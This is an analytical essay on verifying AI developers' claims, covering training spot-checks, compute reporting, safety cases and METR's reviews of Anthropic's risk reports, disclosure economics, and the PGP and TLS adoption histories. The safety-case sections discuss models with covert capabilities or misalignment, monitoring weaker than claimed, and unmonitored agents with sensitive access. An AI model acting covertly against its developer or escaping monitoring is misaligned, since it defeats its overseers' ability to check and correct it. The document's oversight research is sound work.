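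Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 60, using 6% of the original compute. If the developer faked 50 segments, the verifier has about a 95% chance of picking at least one. If the developer faked only one, the chance is 6%. This weakness is minor for a compute report, because a developer can't halve the reported total by faking one segment in a thousand. It matters more if the worry is that a small amount of undeclared data could give the model a hidden behaviour.

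Later work has mostly tried to reduce the storage and computation required. *OVIG* (2026) lets the interval between saved states vary, so a developer can store less evidence if coarser checks are acceptable. *Verde* (2025) applies when two parties run the same training program and get different results. A referee finds the first checkpoint at which they disagree, and the parties rerun only the stretch leading up to it with finer checkpoints, repeating this until they isolate a single step. With 100 checkpoints at each level, they redo under 1.1% of the training, though the checkpoints take up a few terabytes. For frontier models, the obvious difficulty is finding a second party willing to pay for the whole training run.

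*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that avoids saving most checkpoints. It records a compact fingerprint of the parameters at every update and occasionally replays a step. Liu and Sharma tested it on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a model at the top of that range, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. This overhead is low, but the largest model was a hundredth of the size of the one in the example above. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for a university group entering a public leaderboard, one of the uses Liu and Sharma have in mind, but it is much less safe for a government.

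Rerunning also requires the verifier to handle the developer's data and parameters, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest doing the work in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". They judged that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list another open problem, how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

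If these problems were solved, spot-checks would catch a developer that declared only half its training tokens, because the declared steps wouldn't lead from one checkpoint to the next. They could also catch one that kept training after the last declared checkpoint, provided the verifier could compare that checkpoint with the model in use. But they would miss a second training run on other chips, because the developer could submit an accurate record of the first run and every segment would pass.

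If a developer submits no record, the verifier has nothing to rerun. The verifier would have to look for the computing power in other ways, such as by tracking chip sales or electricity use.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly made compute reports compulsory. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, required the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies training, or planning to train, models using more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. The companies had to report their training activities, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

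Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, had a separate duty to report each cluster's location and computing power, whatever they used it for. This came closer to revealing undeclared training than any report on a model could, because a company had to declare the cluster even if it never mentioned a training run. But a cluster of 90,000 H100s fell below the threshold, and at 40% of top speed it could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Its owner would then have had to report the model, and the government would have relied on the owner to do so.

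Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The federal reporting duty therefore lasted less than fifteen months. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP when the duty began, so this period provides little evidence about how well such reports work. It does show that a compulsory regime based on an executive order can end as quickly as a voluntary one.

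### How a safety case works

Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways for decades. A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. For an AI model, the claim might be that it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. The argument could be that the model lacks the ability and the inclination to do so, and that safeguards would stop it if it tried. Evidence for these points would include test results, records of the model's behaviour and trials of the safeguards.

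In October 2025, Anthropic published a report that came close to a safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released it with an internal review and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

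Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much longer, at 186 pages. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) contains eight claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claims 2 to 4 are about the models' inclinations, including that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Claims 5 and 6 are about safeguards, which Anthropic thinks are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the milder kinds of misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model is misaligned in every situation and nobody knows.

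Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that Anthropic has considered the dangers that matter. Every safety case needs a claim like this, and it is the hardest to support, because test results don't reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. Readers can suggest dangers that were left out, but they can't confirm that the list is complete.

### What METR could confirm

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are a good test of what outsiders can establish. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on the danger of AI automating research and development. It found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR also thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence,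 including its own tests of the model.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on October 20 and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

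A safety case that depends mostly on what a model can't do may offer only temporary reassurance. Its support weakens with each more capable model, even when the developer's safety work is as good as before.

Jurkovic and colleagues could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but they couldn't confirm the evidence by reading about it. Members of the public were in a worse position because Anthropic had left some examples in the internal version out of the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even someone who reasoned perfectly from the public report would have been too optimistic.

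Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process. The company deserves credit for allowing publication of a fairly critical review.

METR had much better access for its next review. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like its own employees'. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, draws on extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

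METR's greater access was less useful to everyone else, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it didn't show readers how close the estimate was to 2.

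Both sides of the argument about redaction have a point. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can form their own views and notice if an evaluator is incompetent or too friendly to the company. Without the evidence, the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is probably an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer.

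Some errors in a safety case become known only because the company reports them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter used in its defences against chemical and biological misuse. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so anyone who accepted its previous account believed in a protection that was partly missing. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Zvi Mowshowitz's Substack newsletter, lists other awkward admissions, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. These admissions make it more likely that Anthropic was trying to be honest, but they can't show that its list of problems is complete.

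### Which developers publish something comparable

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that regularly publishes a full argument of this kind. Most of its large American competitors publish test results for new models, along with frameworks for responding to dangerous capabilities. These documents contain some of the evidence for a safety case, but mostly don't explain how it supports a conclusion. Technical reports from the big Chinese developers have tended to describe training in detail but discuss catastrophic risk only briefly.

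Two other arrangements produce risk assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents working inside four companies. Developers that have signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model advanced enough for the chapter to cover, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. This report is close to a safety case, but the public doesn't normally see it.

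| Developer | Main public documents on risk | In METR's pilot | Signed the EU chapter that requires risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full risk reports, some with outside reviews | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Google | Test results and frameworks | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Test results and frameworks | Yes | No |
| xAI, Microsoft, Amazon | Test results and frameworks | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Technical reports | No | No |

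A developer with no public safety case may have written none, or may have sent one to a regulator in confidence. Absence from METR's pilot is also ambiguous, because a company may have declined or never been invited. Cotra argued in September 2026 that companies' safety claims were too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly, and that no company's public claims, even Anthropic's, adequately covered all the important questions about losing control of AI.

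### What the declarations leave out

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale AI into four tasks, two of which concern declared activity. The first is to confirm that developers produced their models as they said, and spot-checks of training help with this. The second is to confirm that those models have the required properties, which registry tests and reviews of safety cases help to do. The other two tasks are to account for all the work done in known data centres and to establish that there are no hidden ones.

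Good compute reports can help account for known data centres. Suppose a declared site has 10,000 H100s, or 900,000 chip-days over 90 days. The verifier confirms that 450,000 were used for a declared training run and 390,000 for serving customers. The remaining 60,000 chip-days could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% of top speed, and only about 5 × 10^24 even at full speed. So the verifier can rule out a secret run above 10^25 FLOP at that site during those 90 days.

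This gives no information about a second site that the developer left off its list. Some designers of verification methods set that problem aside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes a way to record what a known cluster computes and places undeclared computing power outside its scope. Shavit tried to address the problem. In his design, inspectors examine a random sample of a developer's chips for traces of forbidden training. If 2,000 of 100,000 listed chips took part, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if those 2,000 chips are missing from the list, no sample will include them, however large it is. Shavit therefore added tracking of chips from the factory onwards, but noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands that governments might be unable to find.

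Registries, compute reports and safety cases can help a verifier check what a developer has declared, but they cannot establish that the developer has declared everything. Shavit's design also assumes that a developer will break the rules only if it can still appear to follow them. This assumption is sensible for participants, but it does not apply to non-participants because they have no appearance of compliance to maintain.

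## What a developer's silence reveals

A developer that never joined an opt-in regime files no report, so a verifier can only draw conclusions from its silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that such silence should be very revealing. If companies can prove their quality at no cost, buyers should assume the worst of any company that stays silent, so every company except the worst should disclose its quality. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI, staying out of a regime would amount to admitting poor quality, and regulators could learn most of what they needed from which developers had not joined.

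### The argument with five developers

Suppose five developers have safety levels of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Each knows its own level and can prove it. Buyers know that these five levels exist, but not which developer has which, and they pay each developer according to the level they believe it has. If all five stay silent, buyers can only assume that each is at the average, 30. That underrates the developers at 40 and 50, so both publish their results. The remaining three now have an average of 20, which gives the developer at 30 a reason to publish. The developer at 20 then publishes for the same reason, leaving only the one at 10 silent.

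| Developers still silent | How buyers judge silence | Who gains by publishing for free | Who gains if publishing costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 40 and 50 | 40 (keeps 32) and 50 (keeps 42) |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 (keeps 22) |
| 10, 20 | 15 | 20 | Nobody (20 would keep only 12) |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody | Never reached |

With free disclosure, only the developer at 10 stays silent, and buyers correctly judge it at 10. The last column shows the effect of a disclosure cost, which Boyan Jovanovic analysed in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982). If publishing costs 8, the developers at 10 and 20 both stay silent. Silence is still a bad sign, but buyers can't tell the two apart, so they judge both at 15.

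The result also depends on what buyers initially assumed. If they had treated every silent developer as a 10 from the start, the developer at 20 would have compared 10 with 12 and published. A sceptical audience can therefore lead a developer to publish when a more generous audience would not, even though publishing costs the same in both cases.

### Four more ways the argument fails

A developer may be silent because it has no results to publish. Ronald Dye studied this possibility in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of the levels 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. One of each pair has tested its model and the other has not, and a developer can't prove that it has no results. The tested developers at 30, 40 and 50 publish. The other seven stay silent: the five that never tested and the tested ones at 10 and 20. Their average is about 26,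 so a developer that knows its level is 10 gets judged at 26, because outsiders can't distinguish it from those that never tested. A regime can make this harder by first asking whether a developer ran the tests, since outsiders can check the answer at least in part.

Some buyers may not notice a developer's silence. Suppose half assume every silent developer is a 30, while the other half reason correctly. If the developers at 10 and 20 stay silent, buyers rate them 22.5 on average, so the developer at 20 does better by staying silent even when disclosure is free.

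Claims may also be impossible to check. If the developer at 10 can claim a 50 without being caught, all five will claim a 50. Buyers will then go back to assuming that every developer is at 30, whether or not it makes a claim.

Finally, the harm may fall on someone other than the buyer. A customer who uses an AI model to write software loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model to help make a weapon. Suppose buyers give safety only a tenth of the weight they gave it before. The safest developer, at 50, would then gain only 2 by separating itself from an average of 30, so it would not pay 8 to do so. All five developers stay silent, and buyers learn nothing from their silence. With these numbers, even the safest developer would publish only if buyers gave safety more than 40% of its original weight.

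### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a game much like the example above to test whether audiences are sceptical enough. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or show nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

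In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should show it, and a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1. In practice, senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld numbers. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, which suggests that the withholding was mostly not a mistake. For instance, if receivers guess 2.5 when they see nothing, a sender with a 2 is right to hide it.

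Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion among receivers who did not get repeated feedback. That is a concern for AI, because someone who buys from a silent developer doesn't get regular feedback on its true safety level. They may learn it years later, after an accident, or never. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand silence. This seems sensible, but a government would first have to know what a particular developer's silence meant.

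The experiment is limited because the players were guessing numbers for small sums, while a procurement department or a national regulator has more at stake and can hire experts. On the other hand, the players knew that a number existed and that the sender had seen it, while an AI buyer often doesn't know whether a test result exists or whether the developer has seen it.

### When the worst companies join

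Under unravelling, good developers should join and bad ones should stay out, but the opposite can happen if joining is easy and checking is weak. Economists call this adverse selection, as when people who know they are ill are the most eager to buy health insurance.

Online trust seals are a well-measured example. In the 2000s, websites paid organisations such as TRUSTe for a badge that was supposed to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites with and without a seal among about half a million of the web's most popular sites. The study judged trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned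 for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this.

| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy among sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The link remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It also remained when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

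A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Here, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these rates would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

The way TRUSTe worked probably explains this. It relied mainly on sites' self-assessments, and the sites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year. According to Edelman, it had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led it to require a change from a member. Its early members did better on SiteAdvisor's current ratings, which flagged none of the 28 sites that had the seal in January 1998 but 3.4% of the 1,554 that had it in January 2006. (This historical sample differs from the one in the table.) Edelman suggests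 that respectable founding members gave the seal a good name, which less respectable sites could then buy.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an earlier version of Edelman's paper appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Even if both claims are true, the seal may not be informative, because a 12% failure rate doesn't help if bad sites apply far more often than good ones. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's standards were about privacy. Edelman accepts this difference but argues that visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general.

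BBBOnLine ran a stricter scheme, with three dozen rules and a requirement to join a local Better Business Bureau. Edelman found no significant adverse selection there, but three untrustworthy sites are too few to show that the seal was very useful either. Strict checking kept bad sites out but also kept coverage very low. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the scheme to new applicants.

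The White House Accord shares a weakness with TRUSTe. Each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor that withholds approval may lose clients. Nobody can tell yet whether the auditors will be strict, but an auditor that has never withheld approval would be a warning sign.

### What signing meant in 2023

Better evidence is available on an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. They cover matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Apple signed on in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores before discussion, and blamed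 much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

The 16 companies averaged 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The weakest area was the protection of model weights (the parameters a thief would need to run the model), where 11 companies scored zero.

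The companies that signed first scored higher on average, and Wang and colleagues suggest that their business practices suited the commitments better. The date of signing may matter less, though, than whether a company was a large, leading developer with a big safety staff. Inflection signed in the first group but scored only 36.7%, below the second group's average. The other six companies in the first group averaged 74.4%, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the most advanced developers. No company outside the Forum scored above 60%.

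A low score doesn't show that a company broke its promises, because Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, and seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights well without disclosing how and score zero on that commitment. Some full marks also meant little, because companies that made no audio or image models automatically met the watermarking commitment. The study covered only signatories, so it can't show whether they behaved better than companies that never signed.

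A signature on a vague promise reveals little about what a company has done. Signatories' scores ranged from 13% to 83%.

### Who answers questions about safety

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators covering data, computing power, risks and use. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new. The number of companies that cooperated is easier to interpret. In 2024, 14 companies submitted a transparency report. In 2025, the researchers asked 23 companies for one, and seven submitted it.

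The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety more directly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey the institute sent to each company. A score of 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

| Developer | Score, summer 2026 | Answered the survey | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Signed |
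| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Not signed |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | Not signed |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | Not signed |
| xAI | 0.65 | No | Safety and Security chapter only |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | Not signed |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | Signed |

All five companies that answered the survey scored higher than all four that didn't, as unravelling predicts. But answering the survey is one of the indicators, and the answers gave graders evidence they lacked for the other companies. The perfect split also depends on a 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

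The EU Code column is a poorer guide. Mistral signed all of the Code and came last, while Meta refused it and came fourth. Similarly, Anthropic sent no report for the transparency index, yet on average it did better across the main topics than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all sent one, so declining to report to researchers doesn't necessarily mean withholding information from the public.

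### How far the conditions hold for frontier AI

Answering a questionnaire costs little for a company that spends billions on computing power. Wan and colleagues gave companies four to six weeks to respond, and one that declined said its team was too busy. IBM scored 95 out of 100, and Writer, a much smaller company, also came near the top, so thorough disclosure is feasible. The larger drawback is that a detailed report can help competitors or give lawyers material for a lawsuit. These risks are probably highest for the leading developers.

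Copyright holders have sued several developers over their training data, and Wan and colleagues think this discourages openness about it. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each met at most three of the 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs. Anthropic had the best safety score in the other index and xAI one of the worst, so silence about these inputs reveals very little about how dangerous a developer is.

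Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has any evidence to withhold. Only four of the 13 companies in the transparency index both tested their model for risks before release and published the results at release. The other nine may have run no tests, run tests and found nothing alarming, or run tests and disliked the results. Dye's problem therefore applies to AI, because a developer that withholds bad results can look the same as one that ran no tests.

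Some audiences pay much more attention than others. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than those that sell to consumers, and took the top three places in the index. Business customers tend to have lawyers and purchasing departments that ask questions before they sign a contract, so this is some evidence that unravelling works when the audience asks.

Audiences mostly ask about performance. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, while four published tests of risk at release. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a product, whereas a report on its risks may expose the company to legal claims. The most feared harms from frontier AI would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developer, so customers have little reason to pay to prevent them. Of all the conditions, this one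 seems the furthest from being met, and better tests or cheaper paperwork would not change that.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary of the same index, attributes the pattern mainly to how much each company prioritises transparency, and less to industry-wide incentives. The wide range of scores, from 14 to 95, supports that view. If unravelling were strong, a company that stayed at 14 would soon lose customers.

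### When refusal is evidence of danger

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often safe developers also refuse. Suppose that one developer in ten is dangerous, and that 90% of dangerous developers refuse to join. The table shows the probability that a refusing developer is dangerous.

| Safe developers that refuse | Chance that a refusing developer is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 30% | 25% |
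| 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% (the refusal reveals nothing) |

The dangerous developers behave the same way in every row, so the designers of a regime can make refusal more informative by removing the innocent reasons for it. A short form removes the excuse that joining takes too much work, for example, and a confidential filing to a regulator removes most of the worry about competitors. If a developer still refuses when joining is easy, confidential and free of disputed terms, and most similar companies have accepted, the refusal is fairly strong evidence that the developer expects to fail verification.

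Present schemes are far from this. A company could refuse the EU Code because it disputes the terms, as Meta's stated reasons suggest. Meta did answer the safety survey, and it publishes a framework for managing risk. A refusal on principle is most believable when the company accepts some other form of checking, as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have.

Silence is harder to excuse from a company that used to answer, because its earlier answers show that it was able to respond and had something to report. xAI did not return the safety survey in 2026, for the first time since the first edition, and its rank fell from fourth to seventh. The graders also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Together these facts are decent evidence of weak safety work, but not evidence that a particular model is dangerous. A withdrawal can also be innocent. AI21 Labs published its training compute in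 2024 but not in 2025, and it remained one of the three most transparent companies in the index.

Location explains only part of the silence from Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute explained Chinese regulation to its graders so they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by American and European publishing habits. But Z.ai, which is also Chinese, answered the survey, so DeepSeek and Alibaba presumably could have too.

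When a developer has released its model, outsiders can test it themselves, which gives them better evidence than anything they could infer from the developer's silence. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that one such effort found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with openly downloadable models doing worst.

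That option disappears if a developer keeps its model for its own use. Such a developer also has no customers to reassure, so it would gain nothing by proving the model safe. A careful developer and a reckless one would both stay silent, so even a perfectly sceptical observer could not tell them apart.

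## Why PGP stalled and TLS spread

The absence of an attestation becomes informative only when most honest parties have one, so an opt-in regime needs some way to reach high coverage. Two cryptographic systems, PGP and TLS, make a useful comparison. PGP, released in 1991, lets people sign and encrypt email. TLS, which Netscape introduced in 1994 as SSL, encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and lets the browser check which site it has reached. Both began as optional, and the cryptography works well in both. By about 2020, at least 95% of pages opened in Google Chrome used TLS, but very few people have ever encrypted an email with PGP.

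### How PGP works

Like the signer of a content credential, a PGP user starts by generating a public and a private key, but uses them to encrypt as well as to sign. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a secret message that he can be sure came from her.

1. Alice gets Bob's public key, either from Bob or from a key server, a public database where anyone can post a key under any name.
2. Her software signs the message with her private key.
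3. It then encrypts the message with Bob's public key, so that only Bob's private key can decrypt it.
4. Bob's software decrypts the message and checks the signature with Alice's public key, which he also had to get from somewhere.

A stranger could post a key under Bob's name, and Alice would encrypt her secret for the stranger. PGP deals with this through a web of trust, in which people who have checked that a key is Bob's sign it with their own keys. Alice tells her software how far she trusts each of these people to check keys properly. The software accepts Bob's key if someone she trusts completely has signed it, or if several people she trusts a little have. No company or government has to vouch for anyone, but every user has to judge how carefully other people check keys.

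*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested whether ordinary people could manage this. Twelve experienced email users played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email. They had 90 minutes, a manual and PGP 5.0, which had an attractive interface by the standards of the time. Only four succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of those seemed to think the software had encrypted it automatically. Seven encrypted messages with only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read them. Eight got their colleagues' keys, but only three of them worried whether the keys were genuine, and none of those three used PGP's trust ratings.

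Twelve people is a small sample, but a newer program did no better. BuzzFeed News describes a 2015 follow-up study in which nine of ten pairs failed to exchange an encrypted email using Mailvelope, a PGP program for webmail. Only one of the nine got as far as swapping public keys.

### How few people encrypt their email

*27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (Stransky, Wiese and colleagues, 2022) measured everyday use of email encryption, which laboratory tests can't show, by analysing 81.6 million emails from 37,089 users at a large university. Only 5.46% of the users had ever used PGP or S/MIME, a similar system that uses certificates instead of a web of trust. Users signed 2.8% of the emails and encrypted 0.06%.

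Signing was probably more common than encryption because only the sender needs PGP. Alice can sign an email even if Bob has never heard of PGP, but she can't encrypt it for him until he has a key. If 5.46% of people have the software and everyone writes to each other at random, both sender and recipient have it only 0.3% of the time. The first people to join therefore get very little benefit.

Even S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates encrypted only 3.36% of their emails to each other, on average, so a lack of keys can't be the whole explanation. Stransky and colleagues blame the difficulty of managing keys, and found that people who used several email programs signed and encrypted less. In a 2021 mailing-list post, *What ever happened to end-to-end email encryption?*, Dukhovni argues that the main problem arises after delivery, because stored encrypted emails are almost unusable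 and most email programs can't search them. This argument fits the low rate of encryption among people who already had keys rather well.

PGP also stalled partly because email programs display messages without a PGP signature normally, so senders lose nothing by not signing. The largest email providers haven't made signing easy either. *Poor Johnny still won't encrypt* (bfswa, 2025) notes that most webmail services have no built-in support for PGP.

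### Certificates on the web

TLS users don't have to judge anyone's keys. The owner of a website applies to a certificate authority, which checks whether the applicant controls the site's domain name, for example by asking them to put a particular file on the site. The authority then signs a certificate linking the domain name to the site's public key.

Browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust. When someone opens a site that uses TLS, the server sends its certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The browser checks the authority's signature and agrees with the server on a key for encrypting everything that follows, without the visitor having to do anything. Content credentials for images use certificates and a trust list in much the same way. Addresses of sites that use TLS begin with "https" instead of "http", so people usually measure the spread of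 TLS by the share of page loads that use HTTPS.

Because all the major browsers supported TLS, a website could adopt it without waiting for its visitors to change anything, but many didn't. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 in 2015 for a one-year, single-domain certificate. Installing it often took an administrator more than an hour. Owners who went without a certificate had little to lose, since browsers showed their pages without any warning. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for only about 30 to 45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015.

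### How HTTPS became normal

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the web server can request, install and renew them automatically. This automation kept the organisation's spending down to about $3 million in 2018. By January 2019 it had issued certificates for 223 million domain names.

An older authority vouched for Let's Encrypt's certificates, so existing browsers accepted them immediately. Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, a rival way of authenticating websites published in 2012. Browsers would have needed new code to use DANE, but their makers had no reason to write it until websites adopted DANE, and websites had no reason to adopt DANE until browsers supported it.

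About 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some switched on HTTPS for all their customers, so many website owners never had to decide whether to use it.

Meanwhile, browser makers made insecure sites less attractive. In April 2016 Chrome stopped letting them ask for a visitor's location, and browsers later restricted other features to secure sites. In January 2017 Chrome began to show "Not secure" next to the address of insecure pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all insecure pages. Google also gave secure sites a small advantage in its search rankings and helped pay for the free certificates. *Say "yes" to HTTPS* (Google, 2017) lists Chrome among the sponsors of Let's Encrypt.

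| Date | What had changed | HTTPS share of page loads |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Let's Encrypt opened in December | 30–45% (Chrome) |
| 2017 | Browsers had restricted some features and added the first "Not secure" labels | 58% (Let's Encrypt's figure) |
| 2019 | Chrome labelled all insecure pages and required certificate logging | 72–95%, depending on the device (Chrome) |
| Early 2020 | Let's Encrypt issued its billionth certificate | 81% (Let's Encrypt's figure) |
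| About 2020 | No major change | 95–99% (Chrome) |
| 2025 | Google announced a stronger warning | 97% to over 99%, public sites only (Chrome) |

The Let's Encrypt figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Let's Encrypt Hits One Billion Certificate Milestone* come from Firefox users, which is probably why the figure for early 2020 is lower than Chrome's.

Thompson and colleagues announced in October 2025 that Chrome would go further a year later and ask for the user's permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. On October 21, 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the warning was on by default for all users. They explain that people can overlook the old label, and that it appears only after the browser has made the insecure connection.

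The new warning is rare enough for people to tolerate. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes early Google data showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week. Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for sites that a user visits regularly. It also exempts local addresses, such as a home router's settings page, because they can't get a publicly trusted certificate. The sites it does warn about therefore don't have that innocent reason for lacking one.

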